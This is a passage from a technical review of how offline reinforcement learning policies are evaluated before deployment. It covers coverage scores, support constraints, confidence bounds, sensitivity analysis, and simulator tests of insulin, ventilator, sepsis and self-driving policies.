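*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists very high predicted Q-values followed by poor performance as a typical symptom of extrapolation error, and advises measuring how far the policy's actions are from recorded ones. Its simplest score is the average distance from a proposed action to the $k$ nearest actions in the data. For real systems, it recommends also considering the state. For example, an extra 4 units of insulin per hour might be common in the records overall but absent at a glucose level of 80 mg/dL, and a score based only on actions would not flag that dose at that level.

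Once the state is included, someone has to decide how many mg/dL of glucose count as much as one unit of insulin, and the nearest records may change with that choice. One alternative is to fit a probability model to the recorded states and actions and see how likely it makes the policy's choices. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, did this for policies that control six ventilator settings, using 1,252,505 hours of data from 12,572 patients. Their coverage score is the average log-likelihood of the policy's actions in recorded states:

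$$d^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log p(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $p$ is the fitted model. A higher score means the policy's actions look more like the clinicians'. The researchers trained policies with three algorithms and estimated their values with a form of fitted Q-evaluation.

| Policy | Estimated value | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | not reported |
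| Implicit Q-learning, which learns only from recorded actions | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC, which lowers values where several Q-functions disagree | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Among the learned policies, the lower the coverage, the higher the value. From the versions of each algorithm saved during training, Yousuf and colleagues kept the 10% with the best coverage and then picked the one with the highest estimated value. Filtering by coverage first prevents a badly covered version from being chosen because of an inflated estimate. But the cut-off is relative, so if all of an algorithm's versions have poor coverage, one of them is still chosen, as the scores for the last two policies suggest.

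The study also shows that comparing histograms of the clinicians' and the policy's actions, a common check that other researchers had used, is too weak. For tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, the histograms looked similar, yet the coverage scores were −11.77 for implicit Q-learning and −167.77 for EDAC. Histograms show only how often each volume is used, so they can match even when the policy gives those volumes to the wrong patients.

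A policy can also lose coverage when its recommendations are converted into the settings a patient receives. Many systems recommend a range for each setting and leave the exact value to a fixed rule or a clinician. When Yousuf and colleagues converted their best-covered policy's actions into ranges and back into exact values, its coverage score fell from −0.38 to −35.99 using the most common value in each range, and to −2,452.91 using a random one. Fitted Q-evaluation greatly overestimated the values or diverged for every conversion rule except the one using the most common value. An evaluator should therefore check coverage for the exact settings the patient will receive.

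An average score can hide rare departures. A policy that scores 0 in 99% of states and −100 in the other 1% averages −1, which is a better average than a policy gets by scoring −2 everywhere. The score also covers only states in the records, and a policy that behaves normally in those states may lead patients into states outside the records.

### Minimum counts and disagreement with past operators

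A more direct check is to count how often operators took the proposed action in similar states. Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues used such counts in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) to check a policy for children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Their records covered 78 children and just over 6,000 hours. Each hour, the policy could lower, keep or raise each of four settings, such as blood flow. The researchers grouped the children's states into 100 clusters and treated an action as supported if clinicians had taken it at least 5, 10 or 15 times in the same cluster.

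The comparison included one learner that could favour any action, three that could favour only supported actions, and a model that imitated the clinicians. Disagreement is the share of held-out decisions in which the policy's first choice differed from what the clinicians did.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learning | −0.18 | 68% |
| At least 5 examples | −3.04 | 20% |
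| At least 10 examples | −3.56 | 11% |
| At least 15 examples | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% |

The unconstrained policy had by far the best estimated value, and it disagreed with the clinicians on about two-thirds of decisions. Extrapolation error would produce this pattern, but a policy that had found much better treatments would too, because a policy has to disagree with clinicians sometimes to improve on them. However, most of the policy's estimated advantage must come from decisions where the records contain relatively little evidence, which is a good reason to distrust a large gain.

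Low disagreement can be misleading too. Clinicians left the settings alone most of the time, so a policy that never changed anything would agree with them in most hours, including hours when a child urgently needed a change. A disagreement rate also weights trivial and dangerous differences equally.

Counts of 5 to 15 are low for detecting rare harm. Even 15 independent uses will include no case of harm 21% of the time if an action harms one patient in ten, and 86% of the time if it harms one in 100. The uses here are also counted by hour, not by patient, so all 15 could come from the same child. Wider clusters give higher counts, but they do so by mixing children who may need different treatment.

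Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues combined estimated value and agreement with clinicians into a single "balance score". The policy with the five-example minimum scored highest, at 0.65, compared with 0.50 for imitation and 0.47 for the unconstrained policy. However, a high estimated value raises this score even when poor coverage makes that estimate doubtful. The researchers say that neither fitted Q-evaluation nor agreement with clinicians establishes safety.

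*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theory, suggests a decision rule based on a coverage number, which the evaluator estimates from density ratios, effective sample sizes or similar measures. Higher numbers mean worse coverage. Below about 30, the survey considers the data reasonable for cautious learning. Between 30 and 100, it recommends off-policy evaluation before any deployment. Above 100, it advises against deployment until there are more data or the policy is closer to past practice. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and a ratio alone doesn't determine how much evidence there is. If a policy always takes an action that operators took 1% of the time, the ratio is 100 whether the data contain 10,000 examples of that action in a million records or five in 500.

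### When several estimates disagree

An evaluator can also compare different estimators, as in the sedation study, or train an *ensemble* of Q-functions with different random starting points or different samples of the data. The Q-functions should agree where the records contain many examples, but each may extrapolate differently where there are few, so a wide spread in their values is a warning.

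The spread reveals only the part of the error that differs between the members. If $Q$ is the true value, $b$ an error common to all of them and $e_i$ the error of member $i$, then

$$\hat{Q}_i = Q + b + e_i$$

Comparing the members of an ensemble cancels the error $b$ that they share, however large it is. Suppose five networks have seen only standard doses and value a larger dose at 7.6, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4. They agree closely, but the true value is −10, so each is about 18 too high. If the records omit a harm or the reason for a treatment, even networks of different designs will share the error.

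In the sepsis experiment of Bennett and colleagues, repeated runs agreed closely on a value that was slightly too high. Fitted Q-evaluation from five random starting points gave a median of 0.546, with a typical spread of only 0.003. Running the policy in the simulator gave a true value of 0.532, accurate to within 0.002. The error was small, but it was more than four times the spread. Yousuf and colleagues' results also suggest that agreement between estimates can mislead, since the algorithm that relied on disagreement between Q-functions strayed furthest from the data.

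Disagreement between estimators is therefore more informative than agreement. When two estimators give very different values for the same policy, at least one is wrong, though the gap doesn't show which.

### A lower bound on the value

Thomas and colleagues proposed calculating a number that the policy's true value exceeds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. They first rescale the returns so that the worst possible is 0 and the best is 1. They then multiply each return by its importance weight to get $X_i$. If no $X_i$ can exceed $b$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

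$$V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \;-\; b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose each of 1,000 episodes has one decision, the new policy is never more than twice as likely as the operators to choose an action, and the $X_i$ average 0.7. Then $b = 2$, and the 95% lower bound is 0.7 − 2 × 0.0387 = 0.62. If the operators' policy is worth 0.55, the bound is good evidence that the new policy is better.

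With ten decisions per episode, the ratios multiply, so $b$ rises to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The margin to subtract becomes 39.6, which puts the lower bound below 0 and makes it useless, since no value can be negative. Getting back to the original margin would take about 262 million episodes, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of $n$.

Thomas and colleagues met this problem in a simulated task where a weak car has to climb out of a valley in 20 steps. A largest ratio of just under 3 per step put $b$ above a billion, although the largest $X_i$ in 100,000 episodes was only about 316. They solved it by replacing every $X_i$ above a limit $c$ with $c$. Lowering some of the numbers can only lower their mean, so a lower bound on the new mean is also a lower bound on the policy's value. With $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ and $S^2$ for the sample variance of the $Y_i$, the bound is

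$$V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

A low limit throws away real returns, while a high one makes the second term large. In the car task the best limit was about 100, which makes the second term about 0.009. The researchers set the limit using a twentieth of the episodes and calculated the bound from the rest. The plain estimate was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were as follows:

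| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Limit on large values | 0.154 |

Capping the weights makes the bound usable, but the bound is still loose for long episodes. As episodes get longer, the weights become more uneven, so more of the total weight lies above any reasonable cap and the bound falls toward 0. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that the capped bound stayed close to 0 in its own test, and notes that a tight one can take 10 million episodes.

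Researchers can get tighter bounds by making more assumptions. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), resampling the weighted returns can cut the data requirement about tenfold, but the result is approximate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* says that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic, so people assume a normal distribution instead. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) gets tighter bounds by assuming that the true Q-function belongs to a chosen family of functions, but recorded data can't confirm that assumption for actions it doesn't contain.

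Even the strict bound requires the operators' true action probabilities, and it applies only to the average return, so it cannot rule out rare disasters.

### Testing a policy while it is still learning

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the same three researchers built the bound into a learning algorithm. The user chooses a minimum value and a risk $\delta$, and the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a policy whose value is below that minimum.

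In *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024) applied approximate bounds repeatedly during offline learning. In each round, they collected new episodes from the existing policy, used some for training and resampled the others to calculate a 95% lower bound on the learned policy's value. The learned policy passed once this bound exceeded the existing policy's recorded return. On a version of the car task, each round used 20 new episodes for training and 280 for testing. For one learner, the bounds from a learned model and from a doubly robust estimator detected a real improvement by the fourth of ten rounds. The bound from weighted importance sampling never detected one for any learner. Estimates without a bound sometimes exceeded the true value.

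The procedure gave conflicting results on real sepsis records. The doubly robust lower bound eventually exceeded the clinicians' recorded return. The importance sampling lower bound did not, although the importance sampling estimate itself was slightly above the clinicians' return. The learned model's estimate showed no improvement, probably because the model predicted the patients' course poorly. A hospital could have approved or rejected the policy depending on which estimator it chose, and nobody knows the policy's true value.

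Abdelwahed and colleagues also had too few patients to use new ones in each round, so they reused one test set for all 20 rounds. If the 20 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing a policy that was no better, the chance of at least one false pass would be 64%. The tests overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. Using new patients in every round would lower the risk of overfitting to one test set, but the evaluator would still need a stricter threshold for each test to keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%.

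### How much could hidden information change the value?

All these bounds take the recorded outcomes at face value. *Sensitivity analysis* asks how far the value could fall if the operators were reacting to something that nobody recorded. In the version by Bennett and colleagues, the evaluator chooses a number $\Lambda$ of at least 1. The true probability of each next state can then be up to $\Lambda$ times higher or lower than in the records. The worst-case Q-function is

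$$Q^{-}(s,a) = r + \gamma\Big[\tfrac{1}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{-}(s')\big] + \big(1-\tfrac{1}{\Lambda}\big)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau}\big[V^{-}(s')\big]\Big], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\Lambda+1}$$

*CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 2, 6 and 10, so the ordinary average is 6. With $\Lambda = 2$, $\tau$ is one third and the CVaR is 2. The worst-case average is then ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, which is also the average after doubling the probability of the worst state and halving the probabilities of the other two.

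In the invented hospital where doctors treated the sickest patients, the true death rate without treatment was 1.75 times the recorded 20%, which shows how large $\Lambda$ may need to be. With $\Lambda = 2$, the possible death rate runs from 10% to 40% without treatment and from 16.5% to 66% with it. These ranges overlap so much that the records no longer support withholding treatment, or giving it.

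Bennett and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator that other researchers had fitted to hospital records. They generated 20,000 decisions with a well-trained policy and evaluated a riskier, briefly trained one. The reward was 1 when a patient recovered, 0 when a patient died and 0.5 at every other step. The value is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted.

| $\Lambda$ | Worst-case value |
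|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.532 |
| 2 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.338 |

At 0.515, recoveries still slightly outnumber deaths. At 0.338, patients must die in at least 32% of steps (again with later steps counting less), a catastrophic rate. The policy's estimated value is therefore fairly robust to moderate confounding but not to strong confounding. Only the first figure can be compared with a known true value, and the estimates at $\Lambda = 4$ varied considerably between runs.

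The records can't determine which $\Lambda$ is right. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether a shift as large as 4 is realistic for sepsis. A doctor might be able to judge whether an unrecorded sign could double the risk of death, so the most useful result is often the smallest $\Lambda$ at which the new policy stops looking better than the old one.

Two kinds of hidden information can make the method fail. It assumes that the hidden factor varies independently from step to step, but frailty and a family's decision to stop treatment persist. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the effect of a lasting factor can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. The method also multiplies recorded probabilities, so an outcome with a recorded probability of zero stays at zero. If nurses gave a large insulin increase only to patients who were eating well, and none of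 those patients had a dangerous low, the worst case for that increase won't include a dangerous low at any $\Lambda$.

### Estimating the worst outcomes

*Distributional evaluation* estimates how likely each possible return is, while ordinary evaluation estimates only the mean. The earlier dosing policy earns 100 in 98% of episodes and −500 in the 2% that end in disaster, so its worst 5% of episodes average −140. The cautious policy's worst 5% average 80.

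*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends fitted Q-evaluation to whole return distributions. For each recorded transition, the algorithm takes the current estimate of the return distribution at the next state, multiplies every possible return by $\gamma$ and adds the recorded reward. It then fits a new distribution to these targets and repeats. Squared error no longer works as the measure of fit. Total variation distance is a common alternative, but repeated updates with it need not bring the estimate closer to the truth. Wasserstein distance avoids that problem but can give a biased fit when each target comes from a single recorded next state. Hong and colleagues identify a family of measures that avoids both problems.

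A simpler option is to compute bounds on the variance of the return, as *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) does. But variance increases with unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. For example, a policy that earns 76 in 98% of episodes and 676 in the rest has the same mean (88) and standard deviation (84) as the policy with the disasters.

The worst outcomes are the hardest to estimate because few records contain them. If no records do, the estimated distribution may have no bad tail. The method also has to extrapolate for actions missing from the data, as ordinary fitted Q-evaluation does.

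### Choosing which policies to try

Some developers can test several policies on a small scale before choosing one. An online shop might use recorded data to pick five candidates and show each to a few customers. What matters then is whether the estimator puts a harmful policy on the shortlist. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, borrowed a measure from finance to grade estimators on this. For the $k$ policies that an estimator ranks highest,

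$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{value of the best of the } k \;-\; \text{value of the existing policy}}{\text{standard deviation of the } k \text{ values}}$$

This measure requires the policies' true values, so it can be used to compare estimators where those values are known, but not to check a new policy directly from its records. Suppose the existing policy is worth 10. An estimator whose three choices are worth 12, 11 and 10 scores 2.4, while one whose choices are worth 12, 6 and 0 scores 0.4. Both found the same best policy, but the second would also have exposed customers to two policies worse than the existing one.

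Common accuracy measures can fail to reflect this difference. In an example by Kiyohara and colleagues, one estimator underrates good policies and another overrates bad ones, yet both have the same mean squared error and the same rank correlation. Across seven control tasks with ten trials each, the best estimator under the new measure (for $k = 5$) differed from the best under rank correlation in 36 of 70 trials, and from the best under mean squared error in 42.

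However, the standard deviation is a crude measure of risk. If the first estimator's choices were worth 20, 11 and 10, its score would fall from 2.4 to 2.2, even though one policy would be much better and none would be worse. The measure also uses each policy's average return, so rare disasters within a policy may hardly affect it.

### Actions that nobody recorded

A coverage check can show that an action is missing from the recorded data, but not whether the action is dangerous. Suppose two hospitals have identical records, and neither has ever given the larger dose of a drug. The dose would be worth −10 at the first hospital and +20 at the second. Every check on recorded data is calculated from the records, the policy and the evaluator's assumptions, so with the same policy and assumptions it must give the same result for both hospitals.

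Thomas and colleagues point out that a strict lower bound can remain valid in this situation because it in effect gives missing actions the worst possible return. Suppose a policy gives a standard dose worth 6 half the time and the unrecorded dose the other half. If the worst possible return is −10, the lower bound can't exceed 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, even with unlimited records. If the worst possible return is −100, the limit is −47. The bound depends on the worst return the evaluator assumes, and an evaluator relying on it would also reject the policy at the second hospital, where its true value is 13.

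Telling the two hospitals apart requires knowledge from outside the records. That knowledge might come from the drug's known physiological effects, from doctors who review what the policy would have done for individual patients, or from a simulator that can calculate what the larger dose does.

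## What have simulator tests exposed that off-policy estimates missed?

Researchers seldom run a policy in a simulator and compare the result with an off-policy estimate. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. In 45, the researchers judged their policies on historical records alone. Three included a trial with people, covering brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, blood sugar in type 2 diabetes and incontinence after prostate surgery. The other two used a simulator to test insulin policies for type 1 diabetes, which the UVA/Padova simulator models.

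A simulator test can be less accurate than an off-policy estimate, as in Deng and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, where fitted Q-evaluation outperformed learned video models. But in the three medical comparisons below, the simulator was not fitted to the policy's training records. In the insulin and sepsis studies, the simulator generated those records, so the return measured in it is the policy's true value in that setting, apart from random error.

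### Insulin decisions in four-hour blocks

Nurses measure glucose and change insulin rates at irregular times, while most learning algorithms are designed for one decision per fixed step. Researchers usually handle this with *time-binning*, which divides each record into equal windows and averages or sums the data in each. In the review, 43 of the 50 studies resampled their data to regular steps. Sixteen of the studies that Frost and colleagues list used four-hour windows throughout, including the AI Clinician study.

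Binning data into time windows can reverse cause and effect. If a window's average glucose included readings from after a dose change, the learner's input would contain the effect of a dose it had not yet chosen. To prevent this, the recommended method pairs each window's insulin rate with the average glucose from the window before. For example, one window might run from midnight to 4 a.m. and the next from 4 to 8 a.m. Glucose is normal until 5 a.m., when it falls to 55 mg/dL, and the nurse cuts the insulin eight minutes later. The record pairs the cut with the earlier window's normal glucose, and the low appears only in the next state, after the cut. From many such records, a learner may learn that cutting insulin causes lows, and keep the drip running when glucose drops.

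Frost and colleagues used the records of 12,238 real intensive-care patients to measure how often binning data into time windows reverses the order of a glucose reading and the staff's response. Staff raised the insulin rate after a high reading in 39,342 cases, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and lowered or stopped it after a low one in 2,049 cases, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Binning reversed the order in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more of them. This is about what one would expect, since a high reading that is equally likely to come at any point in a window and a response 14 minutes later fall in the same window 77% of the time with one-hour windows and 94% with four-hour ones.

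Averaging also hides dangerous readings. Two hours at 60 mg/dL and two hours at 140 average 100, which is normal.

To see what binning does to a policy, the researchers trained a simulated clinician by trial and error in the UVA/Padova simulator and stopped at about 70–80% of its best performance, which left room for improvement. It made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours and generated a dataset of 10 million steps. The researchers made four versions of this dataset: the raw one, one that treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, and two with two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and ran the results on virtual patients that the learners had not seen. One algorithm imitated the simulated clinician. The other two, implicit and conservative Q-learning, tried to improve on it and gave these results:

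| Training records | Measured return, compared with the simulated clinician | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Much higher | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute decisions | Slightly higher for implicit Q-learning only | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No higher | Far too high |
| Four-hour windows | Lower | Far too high |

For the binned datasets, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. These multiples depend on where the scale sets zero, which here is the score of a random policy, with the simulated clinician at 1. A hospital relying on the estimates would have expected a large improvement from policies that at best matched existing care. Policies trained on four-hour windows did up to 60% worse than those trained on raw data.

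The estimates were wrong because fitted Q-evaluation learned from the same distorted records as the policies. It predicted the return a policy would get if events really happened in the order shown in the binned data. This kind of overestimation can occur even when no actions are missing from the data, and adding more records binned with the same windows would not fix it. A coverage check on the binned data could also easily miss it, because both Q-learning methods keep their policies close to recorded actions.

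The good results on raw data show that fitted Q-evaluation can work well on a medical problem, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The dataset was huge, and the simulated clinician had no private information about the patients. Frost and colleagues also evaluated each policy on the version of the dataset used to train it, so their results don't show whether fitted Q-evaluation on raw records would have accurately valued a policy trained on binned ones.

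Some of the lost performance may come from a change in how often the policies acted. In the simulator, they acted either every ten minutes or at the random intervals, so a policy trained on four-hour steps was never tested acting every four hours. Real nurses don't work to a four-hour schedule either, so the mismatch is relevant to hospitals, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the loss the reversed events caused by themselves.

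Some of these failures were dangerous. With policies trained to imitate the binned records, nearly all episodes ended early because glucose reached extreme levels. The two Q-learning methods had fewer early endings, but they too tended to have the most after training on binned data. The published rate of early endings combines very low and very high glucose, so it doesn't show whether the policies gave too much insulin or too little.

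Shorter time steps may help. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared the usual four-hour steps with shorter ones. One- and two-hour steps gave the best overall results, although the pattern changed with the training method. However, Sun and Tang evaluated the policies on records, and Frost and colleagues' two-hour policies also looked good on records before they failed in the simulator.

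### Ventilator settings on 98 digital twins

A mechanical ventilator can injure the lungs if it applies too much pressure, and too little support leaves a patient with too little oxygen or too much carbon dioxide. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used records from 11,585 patients to train policies that choose five ventilator settings every two hours. The reward was +1 if the patient survived for 90 days and −1 if not, with smaller rewards during treatment for reducing the severity of illness and the driving pressure, the extra pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath.

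They then ran each policy on 98 digital twins. These are not models fitted to the training records, like the twins described earlier, but sets of physiological equations for airflow, gas exchange and circulation, which the team calibrated with data from patients at a hospital in Aachen. The safety limits were an oxygen pressure in the blood of at least 60 mmHg, a carbon dioxide pressure of at most 60 mmHg and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH₂O. The paper gives the share of cases that met all the limits, and each percentage corresponds to a whole number of twins:

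| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Met all limits | Twins out of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.88% | 43 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, which stays close to recorded actions | 0.63 | 41.83% | 41 |
| DeepVent, which uses conservative Q-learning | 0.79 | 34.69% | 34 |
| Yu and colleagues' new method | 0.87 | 47.96% | 47 |
| Double DQN | not reported | 22.45% | 22 |

The study that introduced DeepVent, an earlier system, is one of the 45 that relied on records alone. DeepVent scored far above the clinicians on fitted Q-evaluation but met the limits in nine fewer twins than they did. The new method came first on both measures, but it met the limits in only four more twins than the clinicians did.

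Neither difference is conclusive. If the results for two policies were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about seven patients between samples of 98. Every policy ran on the same twins, so a twin-by-twin comparison might be clearer, but the paper reports only overall rates. Its margins of error, about one twin for the new method, measure variation across repeated runs on these 98 twins, not how the results would change with other patients.

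Double DQN, which has no protection against overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions, was clearly worse. It predicted returns above 1 in unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues treated 1 as the highest possible return, an approximation that ignores intermediate rewards, so they left Double DQN out of the fitted Q-evaluation. This simple check for impossible values identified the worst policy without a simulator, but DeepVent passed it.

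The two tests also measured different things. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the reward, which reflects oxygen and carbon dioxide only indirectly, while the twins showed whether a policy kept within the safety limits, so DeepVent might have earned a high reward while breaking those limits. Unlike the insulin study, this study therefore doesn't measure how much the value estimates were too high, but it does show that a policy can look much better than clinicians on records and still keep fewer simulated patients safe. Time-binning the training records into two-hour windows may also have affected the estimates.

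All these failures were constraint violations, not just lower returns. The combined rate doesn't distinguish between excessive peak pressure, which would point to an aggressive policy, and poor gas exchange, which could mean that the policy gave too little support. For comparison, the clinicians' policy broke at least one limit in 55 of the 98 twins.

### A sepsis policy that stopped treatment too soon

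Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, deliberately set up a case where the records would mislead a learner. Their simulated sepsis patients have four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Doctors can give antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. If at least three signs are abnormal, the patient dies and the reward is −1. If all four are normal and all treatment has stopped, the patient goes home and the reward is +1. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes abnormal glucose more likely.

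The simulated doctors had full information about their patients and followed the best possible policy, except for a random action 5% of the time. The researchers recorded 1,000 of these patients, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, fitted a model to the remaining data, and calculated the best policy for that model. The model assumed that any action missing from the records would kill the patient, so the new policy never chose those actions.

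Weighted importance sampling and the learned model both predicted that the new policy would do better than the doctors. When Oberst and Sontag ran it on 1,000 new patients in the original simulator, it did worse. Excluding unrecorded actions did not prevent the error, because the information needed to judge the recorded ones was missing.

The simulator showed that the policy was bad, but a hospital would not have had this simulator, so the researchers looked for a way to find the problem without it. They used a *counterfactual review*, which estimates what would have happened to a particular recorded patient under the new policy. It runs the learned model while trying to keep the chance factors that affected that patient, instead of simulating a new patient with new chance factors as an ordinary run would.

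To do this, the method draws a random number $g_j$ for each possible next state $j$ and selects

$$s' = \arg\max_j \big[\log P(j \mid s,a) + g_j\big]$$

The numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each state occurs with its probability under the model. For a recorded patient, the program keeps only sets of numbers that would have produced the recorded next state. It then replaces the doctor's action with the new policy's and repeats the calculation with the same numbers.

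Suppose the model gives a 40% chance of death with the doctor's treatment and 20% with the new one. Under this method, a patient who survived the doctor's treatment would also have survived the new one, and a patient who died would have had a 50% chance of surviving. With more than two possible outcomes, another outcome can replace the recorded one only if the new action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. The records can't confirm this assumption, and other models of luck can fit the same data equally well but give different answers for individual patients.

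Averaged over all patients, the counterfactual runs were about as optimistic as the ordinary ones, but they helped identify which patients to examine. About 10% of the recorded patients had died under their doctors' treatment, but the model predicted that they would most likely have been discharged under the new policy. A reviewer could check those patients' full charts, which include information that the model did not use.

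In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five counterfactual runs ended in a quick discharge. The model had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when their other three signs are normal. That was true of most patients, because abnormal glucose was fairly rare. The doctors could see glucose and had reason to continue treatment when it was abnormal, so the records probably made stopping look even safer.

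Here the simulator test exposed a dangerous passive action. Since the researchers designed the case to go wrong, it doesn't show how often off-policy methods agree on a harmful policy. The review also depends on someone having charted the missing information, such as the bypass patient's lung scan in Ji and colleagues' later review of the AI Clinician.

A simpler kind of audit changes one measurement in a patient's record and checks whether the recommended dose moves in a sensible direction. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tried this with lactate, which tends to rise in the blood as sepsis gets worse. One of their two sepsis policies reduced the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to treatment guidelines. They warn that policies can copy what clinicians did when they withdrew treatment from patients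 moving to comfort care, and that fitted Q-evaluation can't detect this. The audit shows that the policy gives dangerous advice, but it doesn't simulate how patients would respond, so it can't show what would happen to those treated that way.

### Recorded drives and closed-loop driving

Developers often test self-driving software on recorded drives. In this *open-loop* test, the software receives a recorded scene and plans a path for the next few seconds. A common score is the average distance between that path and the human driver's. The test then moves to the next recorded scene, regardless of where the software would have steered. In a *closed-loop* test, the software steers a simulated car.

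An open-loop distance measures how closely a policy matches a human driver, not its expected return, so it is not an estimate of the policy's value. But like an off-policy estimate, it judges a policy from recorded data, and it can miss errors that build up. Suppose the software drifts 10 cm to the right every half second. In the open-loop test, each new scene puts the car back where the human driver was, so the error stays small. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after five seconds and may have left its lane.

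Researchers have known about this problem for years. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) reports that Codevilla and colleagues warned that offline results may not show how well a vision-based system drives. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says that open-loop tests can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover from a mistake.

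Open-loop scores can also be too harsh. If a driver waited behind a parked van and the software would have passed it safely, the software loses points for a good decision. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results differ. It also notes that closed-loop results depend on the simulator's dynamics and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking, so the planner may not be the only cause of a poor score.

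Newer open-loop tests score a planned path on qualities such as progress and avoiding collisions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared results from one of these, NAVSIM, with results from a closed-loop test, Bench2Drive. For the eight systems with complete scores on both, the rank correlation between the overall scores was 0.90, much higher than earlier work had found for distance scores. With eight systems, swapping four separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking would produce the same correlation. Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to the tests using different scenes, rather than to one being open-loop and the other closed-loop.

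Part of the disagreement came from cautious systems that gave up progress for safety. They ranked high in NAVSIM but did worse in the closed-loop test, which penalised them for driving slowly and running out of time. Driving slowly lowers the return but is not a dangerous action, so a developer who looked only at the overall closed-loop score could mistake a slow car for an unsafe one.

The open-loop collision score, which matters most for safety, predicted overall closed-loop performance poorly. Its correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.45, compared with 0.83 for the progress score. With only eight systems, unrelated scores would have a correlation at least as strong as 0.45, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that some open-loop scores saturate, which may explain the weak correlation. If nearly every system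 avoids collisions on recorded drives, the collision score can't identify which ones will crash when their own steering determines what happens next.

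## Under what conditions does a simulator test reveal a dangerous action?

In the insulin and sepsis studies, simulator tests showed that policies that had looked good on recorded data were unsafe. A test can reveal a dangerous action only if the simulator can produce the harm, the runs reach the situation where it happens, and the tester counts it as a violation. If any of these conditions is not met, a dangerous policy can finish every run without a recorded violation.

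### What the simulator has to get right

The simulator must represent the variable through which the harm occurs. Oberst and Sontag's simulator exposed the sepsis policy's error because it included glucose, while the model fitted to records without glucose predicted quick recoveries. To check a simulator, the tester can list how each action might do damage and which variable would then cross a limit. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives such a list for a four-legged robot. A run fails if, for example, the body drops below 15 cm, tilts by more than 1.3 radians (about 74 degrees) or hits something with a force above 80 newtons. A simulator that doesn't compute contact forces can't detect the last of these failures. The tester can also run an obviously dangerous policy, such as one that gives ten times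 the usual insulin. If the violation count stays at zero, the test can't detect that kind of harm.

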